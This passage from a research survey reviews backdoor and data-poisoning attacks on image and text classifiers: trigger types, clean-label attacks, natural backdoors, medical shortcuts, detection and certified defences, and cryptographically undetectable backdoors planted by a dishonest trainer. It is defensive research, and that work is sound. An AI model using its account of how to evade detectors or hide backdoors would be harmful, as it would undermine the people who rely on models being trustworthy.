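Less visible triggers needed more poisoned training data. With 2% of the data poisoned, the plain square succeeded 99% of the time, a faint pattern tailored to each image 90%, and a slight warping 59%. With 0.5% poisoned, the faint pattern succeeded at most 50% of the time and the warping 12%. With ten classes, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%, because the test included images that already belonged to the target class.

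### Why AlexNet resisted

AlexNet, an early convolutional design, was one of the four networks and hardly learned the backdoor. When Abad and colleagues froze its layers as they had in the other three, the attack's success rate was close to zero. They then unfroze the network step by step, and the attack began to work once they had unfrozen all three layers of the final block. Even then it failed in most settings, though with a large square as the trigger on the digit images, the success rate could reach 80%.

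Abad and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that AlexNet might have too little capacity, since VGG, the network with the most neurons, was usually the easiest to attack. But size cannot be the whole reason, because AlexNet's final block is almost the same as VGG's, and retraining more of AlexNet made the attack work. The second is the placement of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. Unlike VGG, AlexNet also applies dropout to the signals that arrive from the convolutional layers, which might interfere with learning a small trigger. The researchers say they are not certain and that more experiments are needed.

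Another possible cause is that they left the batch-normalisation layers trainable in the other three networks. These layers rescale the outputs of a network's filters, so training could still amplify a weak response to the square deep inside the network. The version of AlexNet they used has no such layers, so freezing restricted AlexNet more than the others and the comparison was not quite equal. This would fit the finding on medical models that a frozen base blocks triggers to which it hardly responds, but it would not explain why AlexNet still resisted after the final block was unfrozen.

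AlexNet is vulnerable to some attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an AlexNet variant on data poisoned by a different method, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. The success rate was as low as 18% against ResNet-18, a newer network. However, the attacker had tuned the poisoned images to the AlexNet variant. How robust a network seems can depend on what the attacker knows about it.

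### Clean-label attacks under equal conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared that attack with five other poisoning methods in a common test. Two of the six were backdoors, both with correct labels. In the first, the attacker distorts images of the target class and adds a patch to them. In the second, the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker alters images so that the network represents them much like images with the patch, although the patch never appears in the training data.

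The researchers first reproduced each attack roughly as its inventors had tested it. They then tested all the attacks under the same rules. The attacker could poison 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10, but only 250 images, or about 0.25%, when the whole network was trained on TinyImageNet. Each pixel could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner used random cropping and flipping, and the researchers chose the classes at random for each trial. Most of the figures below are averages of 100 trials.

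| Conditions | Distorted images with a patch | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiments | 86% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, last layer trained, attacker knows the network | 5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, last layer trained, attacker does not know the network | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10, whole network trained | 1% | 2.7% |
| TinyImageNet, whole network trained | 0% | 0% |

Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes by the network. The test was possible to pass, since a targeted poisoning method without a trigger succeeded in 26% of trials when the researchers trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. But both backdoors almost completely failed, although they had looked effective in their own papers.

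Random cropping and flipping contributed to the drop by weakening all the attacks, as did the tighter limit on changes to pixels. That limit also applied to the first backdoor's patch, so the network had to learn a trigger that was barely visible during training. Under the theories described earlier, such a weak trigger should need far more poisoned images. The researchers also found that the same poison fraction could give different results on datasets of different sizes, and argue that the percentage alone is a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

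They did not test attacks with false labels. Abad and colleagues did, and a plain square still worked on most of their networks when 2% or less of the training data was poisoned. Together, the two studies suggest that disguising a backdoor makes it unreliable. An attacker who accepts a visible patch and a wrong label can expect success on many image classifiers. Getting past a careful inspector takes more poisoned data, a stronger trigger or knowledge of the owner's network.

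### Comparisons across kinds of data

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) went furthest in comparing attacks under the same conditions. They rewrote 20 attacks and 32 defences in one code base and evaluated 11,492 attack-defence pairings, using four networks, four datasets and five poison fractions. They argue that researchers usually test new methods against too few others, on too few models and datasets, which can lead to false conclusions. A journal version followed in 2025.

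The collection also has a selection effect, because Wu and colleagues left out methods that were hard to implement or whose results varied too much from run to run. Those unreliable attacks are the ones a reader would need to know about. Eight of the 20 attacks assume that the attacker controls the training, so their success does not show what altered data alone can do. The datasets also consist entirely of images.

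A fair comparison across kinds of data would start with tasks chosen before anyone knew whether an attack worked on them. Researchers would give the attacker the same access and the same number of poisoned examples each time, and would publish the failures. TrojAI covered the range of data but was designed to test detectors, while BackdoorBench and the study by Abad and colleagues used common rules but tested only images. Without such a comparison, researchers can only guess the success rate on an untried task, even when the four conditions seem to hold.

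A proof could settle more than any number of tests, because it covers every task that satisfies its assumptions, but those assumptions are hard to check. Li and Liu's theorem requires a trigger that no genuine feature resembles, and Manoj and Blum's requires a learner that fits every training example. An owner with a million PDF files cannot easily tell whether either assumption holds. The DNA experiments show that a trigger can seem rare yet contain one of the most common patterns in the data.

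## Triggers that nobody planted

All the backdoors described so far were planted by someone who altered the training data or the training process. Researchers say a model has a natural backdoor when a fixed change to its inputs redirects its predictions even though nobody poisoned its training data. If networks trained on clean data have such backdoors, part of the weakness comes from how networks learn, not only from the attack.

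### Searching ordinary networks for triggers

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models that others had trained in the ordinary way and searched them for triggers. Forty of the models classified images (20 trained on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10), 14 classified text, and two analysed program code. The published version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), leaves out the two code models.

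They count a change to the input as a backdoor if the model is accurate on clean inputs, the same change makes the model assign most inputs to a chosen class, and a person would still classify the changed inputs correctly. A program cannot check how a person would classify an input, so the search limits the size of the change instead. They took the limits from the triggers in published poisoning attacks.

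For a patch, the altered image is

$$g(x)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\delta$$

where δ is the pattern and m, a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, sets how much of the original the pattern replaces. The search then looks for the m and δ that minimise the average, over a small set of clean images, of

$$L\big(f(g(x)),\,t\big)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{B}\right)^{b}$$

Here t is the target class, d is the size of the change and B is its limit. The constants λ and b make the second term rise steeply as the change approaches the limit. Unlike ordinary training, this procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the trigger.

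The search found at least one trigger in every model and 315 in all. The total is the same in both versions, although they cover different numbers of models, so it may not include the code models. In a VGG-16 network from an official library, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to be assigned to one class. Each of the text models had a trigger of ten words or fewer that worked more than 80% of the time, and the single word "tomatoes" was enough for one model that classified film reviews.

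The next table gives results for some of the trigger types on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

| Type of trigger | Average success rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced | 99.9% | 99.9%, 100% |
| Faint change to the whole image | 95.5% | 73%, 99.6% |
| Small patch | 88.3% | 76%, 96% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 86.4% | 61%, 99.9% |
| Patch that varies from image to image | 83.6% | 59%, 98% |
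| Colour filter | 68.0% | 30%, 94% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 19%, 46% |

These figures favour the attacker because each is the best result among the five or six target classes tried on a network. A trigger with no effect would again score about 10%. The first row is weak evidence, because a person might also change their answer if half of a cat picture became an aeroplane.

The last row shows that warping rarely worked as a trigger on these networks. Tao and colleagues say this is because such distortions do not occur in real images. But slight warping worked more than 99% of the time on skin photographs after Feng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data with it.

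### Where these triggers come from

Natural backdoors found by search closely resemble universal adversarial patterns, which are also computed to fool a trained network. Tao and colleagues compare their triggers with one kind, universal adversarial perturbations, which are faint pixel changes with no particular target class. Their own triggers have a chosen target class and can take more forms, such as a filter. If the triggers came only from quirks of individual networks, they would reveal little about how networks learn from data, so the researchers tested whether the triggers carried over to other networks.

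They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others of different designs. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time. They also trained three networks on different random samples, each containing 80% of the training images. The triggers for all three were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two networks between 81% and 96% of the time. They conclude that the main cause of these triggers is the dataset, which contains simple features that many networks pick up.

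The conclusion is plausible, but the test with random samples adds little evidence for it, because two random samples of that size share about 80% of their images and both come from the same collection. A stronger test would remove the images thought to cause a trigger, retrain the model and check whether the trigger still worked.

A comparison with a vision transformer suggests that some triggers reflect features of the target class, while others depend on something specific to one family of networks. For one pair of classes, a trigger found on the transformer contained visible features of the target class. It worked 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% of the time on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The trigger found on ResNet-50 looked like random pixels, and triggers of that kind rarely worked on the transformer.

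### A hat, a tennis ball and the same data with two histories

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of the cats in ImageNet, without changing any labels. When they added a hat to a picture from another class, the classifier's predictions shifted towards "cat". The researchers planted these hats, but the altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled.

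Their second example required no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to other images made a network more likely to classify them as "deer". The tennis ball is the weaker example, since a picture with a tennis ball in it does show a tennis ball. The hat is closer to an irrelevant cue because a hat is not a cat.

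From these cases they argue that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They define a feature as any function that gives 1 for some images and 0 for the rest. "Has cat ears" and "has a yellow square in the corner" both fit this definition, and nothing in it separates them. Statistical methods for dealing with planted data points assume that the clean data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

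Suppose a dataset contains 500 pictures of cats in hats. They might come from a shop that sells pet costumes, or an attacker might have pasted the hats on. If the files are identical in both cases, the same training produces the same network. Any test that examines only the data or the network must then return the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Records of where the pictures came from could distinguish the two cases, but they are not part of the data.

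Under this argument, some planted triggers can still be detected. Anyone who looks at 500 trucks labelled "bird" can see that the labels are wrong, but only because they know what trucks and birds look like, and that knowledge is an assumption about the data. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves propose a detection method that assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

Attackers have since made more use of ordinary objects as triggers. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) describes triggers such as a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The attacker plants the backdoor by making faint changes to correctly labelled training pictures, none of which shows the trigger object. A main limitation was that other objects sometimes set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker has less control over when a backdoor activates if its trigger resembles natural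 features.

### What medical classifiers learn by accident

Medical networks have learned irrelevant cues without anyone searching for a trigger or pasting one in. The best-documented case involves pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat patients by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so the drain often appears in their X-rays. A network can then learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease, but the patients who most need a diagnosis are those without a drain.

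*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports an earlier result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Nwadike and colleagues used the same network design, trained on the same public collection of X-rays, for their black-square triggers.

The gap does not isolate the effect of the drain, because it compares different patients, and a collapsed lung that needs a drain may also be easier to see. A cleaner experiment would change only one thing in an X-ray. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a program that makes such edits to real X-rays, and the results indicate that current networks trained to detect several diseases may use shortcuts. One disease can serve as a clue to another if the two often occur together, even when the network should judge each separately.

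Marks left by a hospital's equipment can have the same effect. In 2021, following earlier work by Zech and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues documented COVID-19 classifiers that relied on such marks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that neither group could identify which parts of a network were responsible, and looks for the parts of a transformer that read a hospital code stamped in the corner of an X-ray. A network that relies on such a code may do well at the hospital that trained it and then fail at a clinic whose scanner stamps a different code or none.

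*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists further cases, including surgeons' ink marks on photographs of skin, letters marking left and right on X-rays, and traces of the scanner's manufacturer in MRI images. In earlier work by the same researchers, classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used signs of a patient's sex and race that people could not see in the scans.

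*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for making networks ignore such cues, but *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open problem. Changing the network design is unlikely to be enough. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of data, and the datasets mattered more than the networks.

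### A chest drain compared with a yellow square

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* attributes shortcuts to large differences in disease prevalence between images with and without a cue. Poisoning creates such a difference on purpose. In the bird example, all 500 images with the yellow square are labeled "bird", compared with about 10% of the other 49,500. The network has no information about why the two groups differ. Some researchers who study medical shortcuts create artificial ones by adding a red square to images, which is almost the same experiment as BadNets.

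An attacker who poisons the training data can choose both the trigger and the label it produces, but nobody chose the chest drain or its link to pneumothorax. Someone exploiting this shortcut might draw a drain on a healthy patient's X-ray to raise the pneumothorax score, but could not use a drain to hide the disease.

The cue's influence may also be weaker. Without drains, the network still ranked patients much better than chance, so it had also learned some signs of the disease. During training, those signs and the drain usually indicate the same, correct answer, and training does not force the network to follow the drain when they conflict. False labels, such as "bird" on the marked trucks, do force the network to follow the trigger. A clean-label attack creates no such conflicts, so it is closer to an accidental shortcut.

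The shortcut raises the model's score on held-out X-rays from the same hospital, because those images also contain the drains or the stamped code. Testing on X-rays from another hospital can reveal the shortcut, but clean test images from either hospital would not reveal a planted yellow square.

### When the trigger is a real part of the target

One objection is that many natural triggers are not weaknesses, because the network is responding to real evidence. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe an ImageNet network that tells hummingbirds from juncos, another kind of bird. A patch 25 pixels wide that resembled a junco's eyes and beak, placed in the corner of the picture, made the network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. A network that recognises juncos by such features has learned what its owner wanted, and Liu and colleagues consider such triggers inevitable between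 similar classes.

They designed EX-RAY to separate these triggers from planted ones. It first finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes the two classes. If the program swaps the values of these features between a hummingbird and a junco, the network's answers must swap too. It then finds the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the trigger. If a_i and b_i, each between 0 and 1, show how far feature i belongs to the first and second set, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural when

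$$\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)\;>\;c\cdot\min\Big(\sum_i a_i,\ \sum_i b_i\Big)$$

for a threshold c between 0 and 1. In other words, the two sets must overlap enough. A second check allows for random variation in the search by testing whether each set can do the other's job.

The researchers tested EX-RAY on models from the TrojAI contests. In one round, a scanner called ABS caught 254 of 276 networks with a planted polygon trigger but raised false alarms on 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 19 and the correct detections to 198. Across all the tests, it removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections.

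EX-RAY's mistakes fit the argument about indistinguishable features. In one backdoored network, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes were road signs that differed mainly in having a red or a white border. EX-RAY classified the polygon as a natural feature. In a clean network, two signs were so alike that a small, arbitrary disturbance could make the network mistake one for the other. EX-RAY classified the disturbance as planted because it resembled neither sign. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* hypothesizes that natural weaknesses in clean models may explain detectors' false alarms more generally.

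The objection therefore applies to the beak and the antlers, but not to the static-like triggers on ResNet-50 or the hospital codes. A code in the corner of an X-ray is not part of any disease, so a network's reliance on it is a mistake even though nobody attacked the network.

### How much of the weakness is inherent

The shortcuts that medical classifiers learned are the better evidence that backdoors follow from how networks learn. Nobody adjusted those classifiers to make an attack work, and their owners wanted them to recognize disease. They learned irrelevant cues anyway, because ordinary training reinforces any cue that predicts the labels. Poisoning relies on the same process, so its success cannot be due only to the settings that backdoor researchers choose.

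The triggers found by searching trained networks show that a clean network usually responds to some fixed pattern, but not that it responds to any pattern an attacker might choose. The spheres used against LiDAR classifiers, for instance, rarely worked on networks trained without poison. Much of the evidence for natural triggers also comes from one group, since several of the same researchers worked on both EX-RAY and the search of downloaded models.

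The weakness is easier to avoid for some triggers than for others. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images carrying the patches that their search kept finding. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Replacing half the image with half a picture of another class still worked every time. Vulnerability to small patches thus depends partly on the training method, while vulnerability to half-image replacement may be unavoidable in any accurate classifier.

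Planted triggers may be easier to remove than natural ones. Liu and colleagues tried to make five clean and five backdoored networks unlearn their triggers, then measured how large a trigger had to be to work again. The required size grew about fivefold for planted triggers but only 2.3-fold for natural ones. Clean accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point with planted triggers and 2.8 points with natural ones. The comparison is preliminary because it covers only ten networks, but it fits the idea that a planted rule is an addition the network can lose with little harm to its accuracy, whereas a natural trigger often shares features with the task.

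## Whether backdoors can be detected, removed or ruled out

Even if a network learns a backdoor trigger, such as a yellow square, by the same process as it learns a cat's ears, the weakness may still be curable. An owner could safely train on outside data if a program found the marked images first, or if the training method gave a few hundred images too little influence to matter. An owner who buys a finished model has only the model to check. Researchers have proposed defences for each of these situations.

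### What defences assume

Data alone is not enough to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature, so every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues group existing defences by their assumptions and describe how each assumption can fail.

Many defences work only if the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. The owner trains a network on the suspect data, records its internal response to each training image and looks for outliers within each class. The 500 marked images among the "birds" should form a group of their own.

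Other defences assume something about the trigger, usually that it is small. A program then has far fewer changes to check, but it will miss large triggers that look innocent, such as a hat pasted onto a cat.

A defence by Jin and others assumes that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean images. This holds for mislabelled examples, since a truck labelled "bird" does not help the network recognise birds. But a correctly labelled image of a bird with a yellow square added may well help, so a clean-label attack can evade the defence.

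The last assumption is that a model can reach good accuracy using only common features, meaning those that each appear in more training examples than an attacker could poison. If so, the owner can ignore rarer features and guarantee that a small attack will fail. In real datasets, however, many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples.

Attackers who know which defence an owner uses can often design an attack that violates its assumption.

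### Two detectors combined

Tamang tested two methods for detecting poisoned training images, separately and together. Both use a late layer's outputs for each training image. The spectral method finds the direction in which a class's outputs vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The clustering method splits the class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it makes up at most 35% of the class. Without that limit, it would flag part of every class, because the clustering always returns two groups. The combined score is the average of an image's spectral rank within its class and its clustering flag, which is 0 or 1.

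The experiments used the small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier, with five training runs at each poison fraction. The clustering column in the next table gives the share of poisoned images that this method flagged.

| Dataset | Poison fraction | Spectral AUROC | Clustering detection rate | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
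| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays in any run. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it raised none in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images (3.5% and 3.0%) in the other two. Tamang could not explain the difference.

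The failure on CIFAR-10 at 10% poison is more serious, because the backdoor in those networks worked 97.2% of the time. If q is the target class's original share of the dataset and p is the poison fraction, the poisoned share of the target class is

$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the dataset, so with 10% poison, half of the target class is poisoned. A group that large exceeds the 35% limit, which would explain why the method flagged nothing. Tamang considers this explanation plausible but did not inspect the groups. By the same formula, the poisoned group would reach the limit at about 5.4% poison, so the method succeeded only narrowly at 5%.

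Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails at the same point, but the reason may be geometric. If the poisoned and clean images of a class form two equally large groups, the class average lies midway between them. Both groups are then equally far from the average, so the score cannot separate them.

The spectral results on X-rays are probably weaker because images are ranked within each class. With 10% poison, 28% of the target class is poisoned, so even a perfect detector would spread the poisoned images over the top 28% of that class's ranks. Clean images from the other class hold ranks just as high, which limits the AUROC to about 0.90. The measured value was 0.894.

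Clustering could fail worse on small medical classes, where poisoned images can outnumber genuine ones. In Matsuo and Takemoto's attack, about three quarters of the images labelled "COVID-19" carried the white square. Because the method flags the smaller group, it would have flagged the genuine COVID-19 scans if it had separated the two groups cleanly.

The experiments do not show that combining the detectors is better than clustering alone. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, clustering found all of them without a false alarm, while the combined method, which requires both detectors to agree, found only 145. The experiments also do not show what happens after the owner deletes the flagged images and retrains. A detection rate of 91.6% on CIFAR-10 leaves about 42 of the 500 poisoned images in the training set, and 47 poisoned images were enough to backdoor the X-ray classifier.

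### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the network's output on other examples with it. A picture of a rare breed of dog quickly improves accuracy on that breed, whereas another picture with grass in it changes little. In symbols, the strength of a feature φ is

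$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

where g_φ(k) shows how clearly the network favours the given label on an image with the feature, after training on exactly k other images with it.

A successful attack makes the assumption plausible. The trigger has little effect without poisoned examples, so g_φ(0) is low, and it works when all of them are included, so g_φ is then high. Adding examples must therefore have raised g_φ steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's instead.

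The owner does not know which feature to measure, so the method estimates how much every training image influences every other. For each test of an attack, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a list of weights w_z for each image z, so that

$$\text{output on } z\;\approx\;\sum_{i \text{ in the training half}} w_z(i)$$

A large weight w_z(i) means that training on image i helps the network give z its label. Training on one poisoned image helps the network give other poisoned images their labels, as Guan and colleagues also found, so the method looks for a group of images with unusually large weights among themselves. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so a program starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as the total weight within the group increases. It repeats this 1,000 times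 for each of several group sizes and scores each image by how often it ends up in the final group. The owner then removes the highest-scoring tenth of the training set and retrains the network.

The next table compares the method with three others by accuracy on images with the trigger, so a high figure means that the defence worked. The dirty-label attacks come in two versions, and some of the clean-label attacks also distort the poisoned images.

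| Attack and poison fraction | No defence | Clustering | Spectral | Jin and others | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, version A, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, version A, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Dirty-label, version B, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Dirty-label, version B, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
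| Clean-label, distorted, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, distorted, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, undistorted, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label, undistorted, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Only the strongest-feature method worked against all eight attacks. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 86–87% to 83–85%. Jin and others' method did slightly better in six of the eight cases and reduced clean accuracy less in all of them, but it failed to stop the last attack, where correctly labelled poisoned images violate its assumption.

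Clustering was almost entirely ineffective against the dirty-label attacks in this study, although it found more than 90% of Tamang's poisoned CIFAR-10 images at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The two studies used different networks and settings, and a detector this sensitive to them is hard to rely on.

The strongest-feature assumption also failed once, on version A of the dirty-label attack with 5% poison. Half of that training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, more than the network needed to learn the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the images instead of half solved this. The researchers could see the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, whereas an owner would have to guess the right share. The method also removes a tenth of any dataset, poisoned or not, so an owner cannot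 use it to find out whether an attack took place.

### A vote among models that share no data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method that needs no detector and provably limits how much adding or removing one training example can affect the vote among several networks. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k shares, based only on the example's contents. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. The owner trains a separate network on each share, and the networks vote on every new input. Adding or removing one training example changes only one share, so it can change only one vote. For this to hold exactly, training must always give the same network for the same share, so the owner sorts the examples and fixes the random seed.

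Suppose an owner trains 250 networks, and for some input 150 vote "truck" and 100 vote "bird". Each vote that switches from "truck" to "bird" reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 switches, "truck" still wins by 126 to 124. A 25th would produce a tie, which the method breaks by a fixed order of classes. In general, the number of added or removed examples that cannot change the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{winner}}-n_{\text{runner-up}}-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

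where the n's are vote counts and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several classes, the formula uses whichever rival gives the smallest result.

An altered image counts as two changes. When an attacker paints a yellow square on a photo of a truck already in the dataset, the original is removed from one share and the new version can land in another. The vote in the example therefore withstands 24 added images but only 12 altered ones. These limits hold for any trigger, visible or not, and whether or not the labels are false.

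The method reduces accuracy because each network is trained on so little data. The last column of the next table gives the largest number of added or removed examples at which the method can still guarantee the correct answer for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Networks | Images per network | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
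| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | about 390 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

More networks allow a larger lead in the vote, but each network becomes less accurate and their votes are more divided. On CIFAR-10, the best result covers nine added images or four altered ones, while the attacks in the previous table altered at least 750. An actual attack might need many more images than the guarantee covers, but the owner could not be sure of that.

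Accuracy falls because the method assumes that useful features are common. A feature that appears in 20 of 50,000 images is in the training data of at most 20 of the 250 networks, so it can hardly affect the vote, whether it is a planted trigger or an unusual breed of dog.

Levine and Feizi's defence is much stronger against an attacker who can change only labels. In this version, every network learns general visual features from all the images without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own share of the data. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.0% and the method tolerated 392 false labels. This would protect an owner against someone who relabels unaltered pictures of red cars. It does not cover a trigger painted onto the images, because the method assumes the images are unaltered.

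Voting can also force an attacker to poison a fixed fraction of a dataset instead of a fixed number of examples. If a network needs n examples to be useful, an owner with N examples can train N/n networks, and the number of changes the vote tolerates grows in proportion to N. Five million images like those in CIFAR-10 would be enough to train 5,000 networks on 1,000 images each. If the votes split in the same proportions as before, the method would tolerate about 900 changes instead of nine, or about 0.02% of the data. The owner would gain little accuracy from the additional images, however, because each network would still be trained on only 1,000.

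*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends this approach. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, both the original and the extension come within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided they use the learner that needs the fewest examples. Much larger guarantees would then require networks that learn from less data.

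### Filtering and robust learning

Voting appears to avoid the problem of finding the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, an owner cannot avoid it entirely. They assume that the owner knows which patches the attacker might use, for example all small ones, though not which one the attacker chose. A robust classifier must give the right answer whichever of these patches someone applies, so its error is

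$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,h(\text{patch}(x))\neq y \text{ for some allowed patch}\,\big]$$

An owner can train a network to lower this error directly, a method called adversarial training. If the yellow square is an allowed patch, the network must still label a clean image of a truck "truck" after the square is added. But a poisoned image of a similar truck with the square is labeled "bird". The network could fit both labels only by memorizing individual images, which the theorem's assumptions rule out when there is enough data. So if the training error stays high, the owner knows something is wrong with the data, and if it is low, the classifier is robust. In Manoj and Blum's trials with handwritten digits, the training error rose as they added more poisoned images.

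They then prove that a solution to either of two tasks gives a solution to the other. The first task, filtering, is to remove enough poisoned examples for adversarial training on the rest to produce a robust classifier. The second, robust learning, is to produce such a classifier by any method. An owner who can filter the data can then train on what remains. An owner with a robust classifier can, roughly speaking, use it to find examples whose labels differ from its predictions.

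The equivalence depends on several conditions besides knowing the allowed patches:

- The clean examples must be numerous enough, and the VC dimension of the robust error must be finite.
- Going from filtering to learning, at most a third of the training set may be poisoned.
- Going from learning to filtering, at most a sixth may be poisoned, and the learning method must be able to cope with twice the fraction present.

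The equivalence concerns how much data the tasks need. It extends to computing time only if the owner can minimise the robust error efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers but may be intractable otherwise. Manoj and Blum leave open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning.

Under these conditions, no training method can succeed where filtering is impossible, so research on filters is relevant to robust training. But the conditions assume that the trigger is on a list of allowed patches, and an attacker could use one that isn't, such as a hat.

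### A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor completely

Everything so far assumes an honest owner who holds the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an owner who pays a company to train a model and then inspects the result.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. The company adds a signature check to the finished model. Someone with the secret key can then slightly alter any input so that it contains a valid signature, which makes the model give the wrong answer. An inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, because doing so would mean forging a signature.

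A person who read the model's code might notice the check. The second construction avoids this weakness, but it applies to a particular way of learning, in which the features are random and training only determines how to combine them. The company uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector with the weights, architecture and training data has no efficient way to detect the backdoor. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that no efficient program can solve certain problems.

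Even so, an owner may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Christiano and colleagues report that the same researchers showed how to turn a backdoored model into a sound one if the model's outputs change smoothly with its inputs. Later work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others does this for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Deep image classifiers do not generally satisfy these conditions.

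### Judging one input at a time

Christiano and colleagues make the defender's task easier. In their game, described earlier, the defender only has to decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor, not whether the model contains one. The attacker also has to pick the original classifier before learning which random input will be the trigger. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the original and altered classifiers look interchangeable, and no defence would work.

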